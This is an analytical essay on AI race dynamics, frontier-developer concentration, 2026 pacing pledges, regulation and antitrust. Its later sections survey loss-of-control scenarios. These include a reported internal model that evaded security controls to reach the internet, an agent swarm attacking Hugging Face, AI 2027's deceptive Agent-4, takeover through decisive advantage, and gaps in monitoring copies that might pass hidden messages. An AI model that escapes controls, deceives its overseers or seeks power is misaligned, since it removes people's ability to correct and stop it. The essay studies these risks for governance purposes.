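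*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that can go on forever. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the best AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced at full speed, and by 10 percent if they kept to the pace of safety research. Racing together then pays better than pacing together only if the risk of disaster is below about 10 percent a year. Even when the risk is higher, each firm may be tempted to pull ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they studied. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.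 When the danger is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that has gone too far ahead of safety research stops until either the research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it can backfire.

In a one-time race, a team can use information about a rival's progress only to decide how much to skimp on safety, but in a continuing race, a firm can also use it to check whether its rival is keeping to the slower pace and respond if it isn't. Fudenberg and Koh found that the slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Frontier developers are in a continuing race and can hide capabilities through internal deployment,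 so this result probably applies to them better than Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information.

### Accidents and winners

Armstrong and colleagues' model already includes harm to the company that causes an accident, because a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The risk of losing customers, facing lawsuits or going bankrupt therefore doesn't by itself make the model too pessimistic. But as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally. It leaves out accidents that ruin the careless company and spare its rivals.

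The difference can be large. Suppose that when Alder's AI fails, only Alder suffers, and Birch then succeeds in its place for a payoff of 1. Birch now has a good reason to let Alder go first. Working through the same steps as before gives

s = (1 + ∆)/(1 + e)

With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, Alder's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.73 if an accident harms only Alder and Birch takes over the prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) found a much smaller effect in a different model, where a careful team spared by a rival's accident just keeps its own earnings. When the race in that model could end early, it made little difference whether an accident harmed only the careless team or its careful rival too. Fear of losing business to a rival is therefore a good reason to expect companies to take care over outages and faulty updates, but a much weaker reason to expect care over loss of control, which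 could harm every company at once.

The models also cover very little of what happens after a safe victory. Armstrong and colleagues count any AI that works as a success, and enmity measures only how much the losing teams mind losing. People outside the race have no payoff in their model, and Gan's model also leaves out losses to anyone but the companies. By this standard, a single developer with no rivals is ideal because it has no reason to hurry. But nobody would be there to stop that developer from using its AI to seize power, and a lead long enough to make the AI completely safe might also be long enough to do that.

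## Whether a few developers are easier to slow down and regulate

Matthew Barnett thought a small number of developers would be easier to control, and that this might roughly offset the danger of many products inheriting one flaw. In 2026 several leading developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and asked governments to help slow it down, so the year is a good test of his view.

### Why small numbers should help

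A pact to slow down is likely to hold only if the companies trust each other to keep it. Among *n* companies, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might suspect each other, which is one pair for two companies, ten for five, and 1,081 for the 47 developers in the OECD's widest count. Fewer companies are also cheaper to inspect. A government could keep a team inside each of five companies, but could hardly do so for 47.

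Frontier training is also hard to hide. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres needed roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. A government with influence over TSMC and Nvidia can track chips or withhold them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has backed three export-control bills, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

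But nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing, so a company could promise to stop training, carry on, and claim that the chips were serving customers. Checking such a promise probably requires people inside the company. Having few developers also makes each refusal to join a pact more serious, because two leaders can't form a pact if either refuses, while 46 of 47 equal developers may hardly notice that one stayed out.

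### Which developers the current laws cover

Lawmakers have had little trouble writing rules that apply only to the largest developers.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
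| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies as in California | January 2027 |

Epoch AI counted 12 developers that had passed the European threshold by mid-2025, and only one or two that had passed the American one. More have probably passed the American threshold since, most likely from among the five with the most chips. Companies that build on someone else's model are mostly exempt. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did.

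The thresholds leave gaps. California's law uses the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic's was $386 million in 2024. If the law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have avoided the heavier duties while training some of the world's best models. A company that sold nothing and used its model only for its own research would avoid them however capable the model was. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just short of the European compute threshold, although the Commission can designate a model below it. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below that threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after about 27 months a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶.

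Most of the American duties involve disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. That last duty covers models that never appear in market data. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. At its October sales rate, Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half minutes. SB 53 does not let the state stop a training run. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, though this gives it more control over sales than over training.

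Even if only a few companies are regulated, their disclosures may be uninformative. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. He doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a reluctant company from gaming it.

Anthropic itself wanted stronger law. In June 2026 it argued in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient.

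### What the developers did in 2026

The table separates what companies did individually, what they did jointly and what they asked governments to do.

| 2026 | Individually | Jointly | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to July | Anthropic drops a pledge to pause, and holds back a model | | Power to block dangerous models |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses training twice; Anthropic and then OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | White House accord | Help with industry-wide limits on pace, and an antitrust waiver |
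| 30 November to 4 December | Anthropic delays a training run | Deadlines for the accord; a British set of principles | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and power to stop training |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race models, too, a developer's caution depends on its lead.

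Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, it did hold back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him, is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's promises. It describes a slowdown pledge from earlier in the year that applied only if every rival slowed down too, so Anthropic might never have to keep it.

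In June both leading developers asked for federal law. OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into national law, which it called "reverse federalism" (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The two companies differed over state law. Anthropic opposed overriding it unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, while OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* objects to a "50-state patchwork" for today's technology.

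In July, AI industry staff published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) linked to it in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face that summer. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states.

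Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposals the same day, and OpenAI later promised to admit evaluators too. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others. However, thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

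OpenAI has paused its work most abruptly. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. It said this put it at a competitive disadvantage (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). OpenAI made both pauses after accidents, without waiting for any rival to agree.

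The first joint commitment came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Having so few leading developers clearly helped, since one event at the White House was enough to collect the leading American developers' signatures. But five of the ten developers that had matched the best model of a year earlier did not sign. These were Thinking Machines and four Chinese developers.

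### The delays of 30 November

Two months later, Amodei wrote in a sequel that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

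In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Risk assessments would start when a company begins training a model or using it internally. Regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would set the capability thresholds, and Amodei suggested no numbers for them.

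Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for common standards so that companies don't lose out by taking longer over testing. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios article, notes that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay.

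Voluntary commitments expanded slightly in December. On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train models. News came a day later that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

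Every delay so far has therefore been one company's own decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as the seven weeks a typical model has held the record on Epoch AI's index. At its recent rate, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks.

Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. As supporting evidence, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, though it has since put further frontier releases on hold.

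Google doesn't seem to have slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical repost of news and commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are a poor guide to training, so this doesn't prove that Google was racing, but it shows that publicly endorsing pacing commits a company to very little.

### Sharing safety information or agreeing on pace

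The companies would have taken some legal risk by agreeing on a joint delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, so good intentions are no defence. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

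Under antitrust law, a pact to slow down could count as a limit on output. Holland & Knight's briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety motive is unlikely to save a pact that a court treats as *per se* illegal. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company chooses its own timetable, would look very different to a court. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

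The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

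The claim is weak in that executives who praise an essay on the same day may not have agreed to do anything. Google's run of releases is also hard to reconcile with membership in a cartel meant to slow development. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American courts have long protected competitors who lobby together, which may partly explain why the companies have been much bolder in their requests to Congress than in their promises to each other.

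Amodei had asked the government to mediate between the companies or issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Past and present antitrust officials mostly sided with Altman on this point. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their views:

| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Suspicious of regulation combined with an exemption |
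| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law is flexible enough, and any frontier developer with a concern can have a meeting |
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Existing laws already deal with dangerous products |
| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the antitrust division | Genuine safety work needs no exemption, because the law doesn't forbid it |

Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably share incident reports, descriptions of attacks and defensive methods on the same basis. That basis does not extend to release dates, training budgets or the pace of research, because companies compete on them. The Mondaq analysis notes that each company may slow development of its own models whenever it likes, but that a coordinated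 slowdown "may raise greater concerns".

The US Justice Department was reportedly considering new antitrust guidance, and it can already review a company's specific plan and say whether it intends to sue. Neither the guidance nor a review would bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law.

Concentration therefore makes a voluntary pact easier to reach, which is also why antitrust officials distrust agreements among a few companies. In a market of 47 equal developers, a promise by five of them to slow down would hardly affect customers. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

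### Whether rules would protect the leaders

Many critics think the leaders want such a law because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but that make no sense for the many small custom models businesses use. Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Some smaller technology companies have raised similar worries about the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

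Sacks is right that fixed costs are a larger burden for smaller companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales, but less than 0.1 percent for Anthropic at its October rate of $81 billion a year.

But his example doesn't fit Amodei's proposal, which covers only frontier companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare companies that aren't working at the frontier, and OpenAI likewise says that most developers and open-source models should face minimal extra burdens. The companies most likely to suffer are the few trying to reach the frontier. For one that has to spend $2 billion on a training run, another $50 million for compliance adds 2.5 percent, so compute would still be a far bigger barrier.

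Safety advocates point out that people can download some small models and remove most of their safeguards, so a law that exempts every small developer also exempts some dangerous models.

Other critics object less to the rules than to who is proposing them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects pacing to shield Anthropic, especially from open-source competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

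A company can be both self-interested and sincerely worried, and Anthropic has asked for some things that would hurt it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any reduction in companies' liability for harm. His waiting period would also most burden whichever company had just trained the best model. Ferguson's objection is harder to answer. If companies can already share safety information legally, a waiver would mainly add permission to discuss the pace of development, and that is where the leading companies could most easily protect themselves.

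Whether a limit protects the leading developers depends largely on whether it also applies to followers. A limit that stops only the leaders gives everyone else a chance to catch up, while one that freezes every developer where it stands keeps the leaders ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports on critics who fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leading companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. That could happen under a freeze, or under capability limits that followers also reach, but it is much less likely when one leader delays its own model.

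### How quickly followers would use up a pause

The best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly four to seven months. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and stop for d months, while followers continue at a fraction g of their normal speed. Then

remaining lead = L − g × d

If the leaders are six months ahead and pause for three months, they keep a three-month lead when followers continue at full speed, and a lead of four and a half months when followers continue at half speed. Followers might well slow down, because they learn from the leaders' models and published methods. But at first they would still have months of the leaders' existing progress to absorb, so they would probably continue at close to full speed until they had nearly caught up.

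A waiting period on every new model would add up. Suppose a leader produces a new generation every six months, and the wait adds two months to each. A follower that doesn't wait gains two months per generation and closes a six-month gap after three generations, or two years. The leader would probably lose less than this, since it can do safety tests during the wait and continue its research with older models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, which would slow Chinese followers if the controls worked.

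A pause among the leaders can't stop the spread of capabilities that already exist. If a leader stops because its newest model is dangerously good at finding software flaws, an open-weight developer may reach the same level within about half a year, and once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The pause still gives software companies those months to fix the flaws. A pause does more against dangers that only future models would pose, because a follower would have to pass the leaders with fewer chips and no better model to copy.

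In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that costs were falling and the number of developers was rising so quickly that stopping everyone would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Slowing the most expensive training runs is a smaller task because it involves perhaps ten companies in two countries. One act of Congress could bind the American companies, but limiting the Chinese ones would need Beijing's agreement. By the autumn, the White House had announced only a hotline for reporting incidents and a plan to encourage further cooperation.

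## Scenarios in which AI systems escape human control

Slowing AI development matters most if it might otherwise lead to *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Writers have described several ways this could happen, and each depends on a different kind of AI industry. One requires a developer far ahead of the others, while another could happen without a leading developer.

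Writers also disagree about what losing control means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing definitions and finds that most are about people failing to constrain an AI system. It proposes defining control instead as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, automated systems might disrupt the food supply so badly that nobody could repair it.

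### One project far ahead of the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It depends on a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary by KatjaGrace (2014), summarizes his definition of the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

In Bostrom's account, a project builds an AI that does most of the work of improving itself. Progress then speeds up so much that a rival a few months behind is soon outmatched, even if the rival's AI has started to improve itself too. The winning AI, or whoever controls it, can stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use this advantage. Most people wouldn't risk their own destruction for an even chance of ruling the world, but an AI might not be so averse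 to risk.

Leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If an AI needs only weeks to become overwhelmingly capable, a lead of that length is enough for it to do so before the next project catches up, provided the leader keeps its methods private and governments don't intervene. The size of the lead over the nearest rival therefore matters much more than the number of rivals.

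Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the opposing view in a piece that Katja Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor earns more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He also argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive, the equivalent of having $10 trillion, to outcompete everyone else.

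Budgets have grown a great deal since 2014. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, so it would need only a 200-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. Whether a lead could supply that increase depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose the leader's productivity doubles every *d* months and everyone else repeats its progress *L* months later. Then

leader's productivity ÷ followers' productivity = 2^(L/d)

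A ratio of 200 takes about 7.6 doublings. With a one-month lead, productivity would have to double every four days, which would take something like Bostrom's sudden takeoff. With a two-year lead, it would have to double only about every three months. That is still extraordinary, roughly fourteen-fold growth in a year, but it wouldn't have to be sudden.

Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the others. He saw intelligence as being good at many separate mental tasks, so a project would have to improve thousands of components faster than everyone else combined. General models have weakened this objection, because training on broad data improves many skills at once. But several companies can do that kind of training, which still supports his doubt that one could get far ahead.

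The opposite worry is that even a gradual takeoff might be enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this by analogy with history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He later added a note that his argument contained a big mistake, so it gives the idea little support.

The public record of 2026 doesn't look much like Bostrom's scenario. A top model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other. Developers have also mostly sold their models, as Christiano expected. KatjaGrace points out that an AI could outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies. The public record is open to doubt mainly because the rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos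 for about four months.

### How long a head start would have to be

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, ask when one power-seeking AI could disable a second before the second could protect itself. In their basic model, both AIs take the same time to develop to the point where they can act, but the second starts later. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three. If the second AI starts one month after the first, its defence is ready after four months and both survive. If it starts two years later, the first AI finishes its attack long before the second can begin its defence. The time both AIs spend developing has no direct effect on the result because it delays them equally.

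A short lag between two AIs isn't necessarily safe, because an attack that took five days would succeed against an AI that started a month later, however fast its defence. In one illustration of the model, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. The few weeks that usually separate OpenAI and Anthropic would prevent a single winner only if an attack took longer than that, and nobody knows how long one would take. The model leaves out people, who might notice a dangerous AI and shut it down before it was ready.

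Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several powerful AIs would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. A single AI would then have a 90 percent chance of being misaligned. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, and people might survive by forming a coalition with them.

That argument holds only if the AIs succeed or fail separately, and the structure of the industry affects whether they do. The table applies the same 10 percent to different numbers of developers, with one AI each.

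| | 1 developer | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one AI is aligned, if they fail independently | 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| Chance that at least one AI is misaligned, if they fail independently | 90% | 99.999% | almost 100% |
| Chance that at least one AI is aligned, if all share the same flaw or none has it | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, every developer uses the same faulty training method, so fifty developers would be no safer than one. Real developers are probably somewhere between the extremes, since models from different companies share many mistakes.

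The middle row is the more serious problem for the argument. With five or more developers, a misaligned AI is almost certain to exist, so safety depends on whether the other AIs can contain it. They might manage that if defence is easier than attack, but not if one AI could release a pathogen that nobody had time to stop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that wars between AIs could also kill people who had no part in them. Bostrom also objects that rivalry between AIs doesn't make any of them care about people. Modern humans competed with one another too, and that didn't protect the other human species they displaced.

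### Many copies of one model inside one company

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, needs a much shorter lead. Kokotajlo was one of its main authors. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its best models to do its research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one model as programmers. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.

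In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-4 has learned to pursue success in research rather than the goals its developer, OpenBrain, wrote down. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that it is deceiving them and have to decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In one ending, they keep using it, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they restrict Agent-4 and go back to models they can understand better.

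The danger in this story comes from both a close race and a large gap between internal and released models. OpenBrain has no decisive strategic advantage when it makes its choice. With a two-year lead, it could have stopped. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which the last part of the safety work takes six months and can begin only once the AI is otherwise finished. A company with a two-month lead would be overtaken four months before finishing that work. The safer ending relies partly on further concentration. The American government makes trailing companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

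Several of the scenario's conditions are partly in place. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a share of 20 percent would not be a big jump. Developers already use their models for research before releasing them. However, Chinese developers are four to seven months behind, compared with two months in the scenario, where the Chinese company is so close partly because it stole an earlier model. The largest uncertainty is Agent-4 itself, because nobody has shown that training would produce a model that has its own long-term goals and can hide them from the people testing it.

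In the 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned that companies may supervise a model less strictly when they use it internally than when they sell it. Automated research could then speed up without outsiders noticing. A model that writes code for its successor also has access that no customer would get. Anthropic's new 14-day wait is aimed at internal use, although a model that can conceal its goals might pass two weeks of tests.

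The scenario also depends on the copies cooperating. A critic commenting on Barnett's 2023 essay on foundation models argued that they would, because copies of one model have the same parameters and training and so have little to disagree about. On this view, people would have no rival factions to play off against each other. Barnett replied that a model's values depend partly on its instructions, which differ from copy to copy, and that nobody had yet seen copies of GPT-4 coordinate.

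If the critic is right, a developer should be wary of using one copy to watch another. Another commenter suggested having models from different developers check each other and wiping each copy's memory between tasks. The copies should also pass on only the information the next step needs, which would leave little room for hidden messages. These measures would make the agents slower and less useful, so a developer with a rival close behind would have a reason to skip them.

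More developers would mean more places where copies of a model run internally could get out of control. If each developer had an independent 2 percent chance of this in a given year, the chance of it happening to at least one of them would be 2 percent with one developer, almost 10 percent with five and 64 percent with fifty. But if fifty developers shared the same chips equally, each could run only a tenth as many copies as each of five could, and the others would have comparable models to help with the response. Accidents would therefore probably be more frequent but smaller with fifty developers than with five.

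### Harm that no single system causes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes dangers that don't require any single AI system to behave badly, and calls them systemic. A company can usually switch off an AI that misbehaves, but it is harder to know what to switch off when every system is working as intended.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described one such scenario in detail in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies in every industry start using AI to manage their operations. Those that hand over more decisions grow faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually this "production web" works too quickly for people to follow, and regulators hesitate to interfere because it supplies so much of what people buy. It slowly uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

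Critch stresses that replacing any one company or AI in the story would change nothing, because another would take over its role. A hypothetical example shows how competition can shift a market toward full automation even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose companies that keep people in charge start with 90 percent of a market and grow by 5 percent a year, while fully automated companies start with 10 percent and grow by 20 percent. The automated companies would have 30 percent of the market after ten years and 62 percent after twenty. Governments would also have a long time to pass a law in response.

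Christiano objected that AIs that really served their owners would warn them of the coming disaster. If the AIs stay silent, that is partly an ordinary alignment failure. This is a good objection to the final stages of the story, when people are running out of water. It works less well for the early stages, because a warning doesn't help an owner who would go out of business by acting on it alone. Fishing fleets, for example, have emptied fisheries that everyone knew were collapsing.

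*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and governments could each drift away from what people want, until people could no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At present these institutions need people. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it would have less reason to do so if it relied on taxes from automated companies. Changes in one area also make the others worse, since people who earn less have less influence over politicians.

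*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes handing decisions to AI from permanent disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control.

Both scenarios require fierce competition among the companies and governments that use AI, but not a dominant AI developer. Such competition can easily arise with one developer or fifty. Anthropic alone has thousands of large business customers, and all of them have competitors. Many of these customers can easily switch to OpenAI, but switching doesn't make them less dependent on AI. A company that has dismissed the people who understood its work may be unable to stop using AI altogether, and competition among developers won't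 solve that problem.

A single developer could in theory stop the process by limiting what its customers may automate. If there were five developers, they would all have to agree on limits, and if there were fifty, customers could nearly always find one that imposed none. But even a single developer might well decline to set limits, because they would reduce its sales. If it did set them, its management would be deciding how much of the economy people should run.

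### General intelligence from a network of agents

Most safety tests examine one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents. Each agent would have limited skills or tools, but the agents could hire one another and combine their abilities to do things that none of them could do alone. For example, one might find documents, another extract figures from them, a third run calculations, and a fourth plan the work.

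The idea resembles Drexler's services, but he expected people to direct the work and judge the results. In a network that forms through millions of small transactions, there may be nobody who designed the whole or is watching it. Its abilities could also increase suddenly when somebody adds one missing skill or a better way for agents to find each other.

Current regulation would probably miss a network of specialised models. Five models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each would all fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵, even though their makers had used twice that amount in total. Neither the total compute nor separate tests of each model would measure what the network can do.

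General intelligence could first appear in a network of specialised agents only if those agents were cheaper than one general model and agents from different companies could easily communicate and pay each other. The evidence on cost is mixed, and most successful teams of agents so far consist of general models assigned narrow roles. Networks of such models could do more than any single agent, but general intelligence wouldn't first appear in them, because their members would already have it.

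If one company supplied all the agents in a network, they would share the weaknesses of its model and might cooperate more closely than anyone intended. But that company would handle every request and could look for suspicious patterns. If the agents came from fifty developers and many open-weight models, no company would see more than a fragment of the traffic. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside controlled markets with limited contact with the outside world, auditable records, and reputations that agents lose if they misbehave. Such a market would need an operator, which could itself become very powerful.

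### One, five or fifty developers, and short or long leads

In this table, the lead is how far the leading developer is ahead of its nearest follower, counting unreleased models. If there is only one frontier developer, the follower is the next company behind it.

| Scenario | One developer | Five developers | Fifty developers | One-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Most likely, with no comparable AI to resist it | Possible if one pulls ahead | Less likely, since the nearest rival is probably close | Needs a takeoff or an attack that lasts days or weeks | Possible with much slower progress |
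| Copies inside one company act together | No race, but no outside model to check the copies | Possible in any of the five, and rivalry discourages a pause | More accidents, each with fewer copies | The leader can hardly stop to fix a problem | The leader has time to stop, but a hidden problem also has longer to grow |
| Many systems cause harm together | Possible, though the supplier could limit all its customers | Possible, and five suppliers would have to agree on limits | Possible, and only a law could set limits | Little effect | Little effect |
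| A network of agents becomes generally intelligent | Less likely to come from a network, but one company could watch it | Possible, with the traffic split among five companies | Most likely, and hardest to watch | Agents are similar in strength, so a network adds more | The leader's own model probably gets there first |

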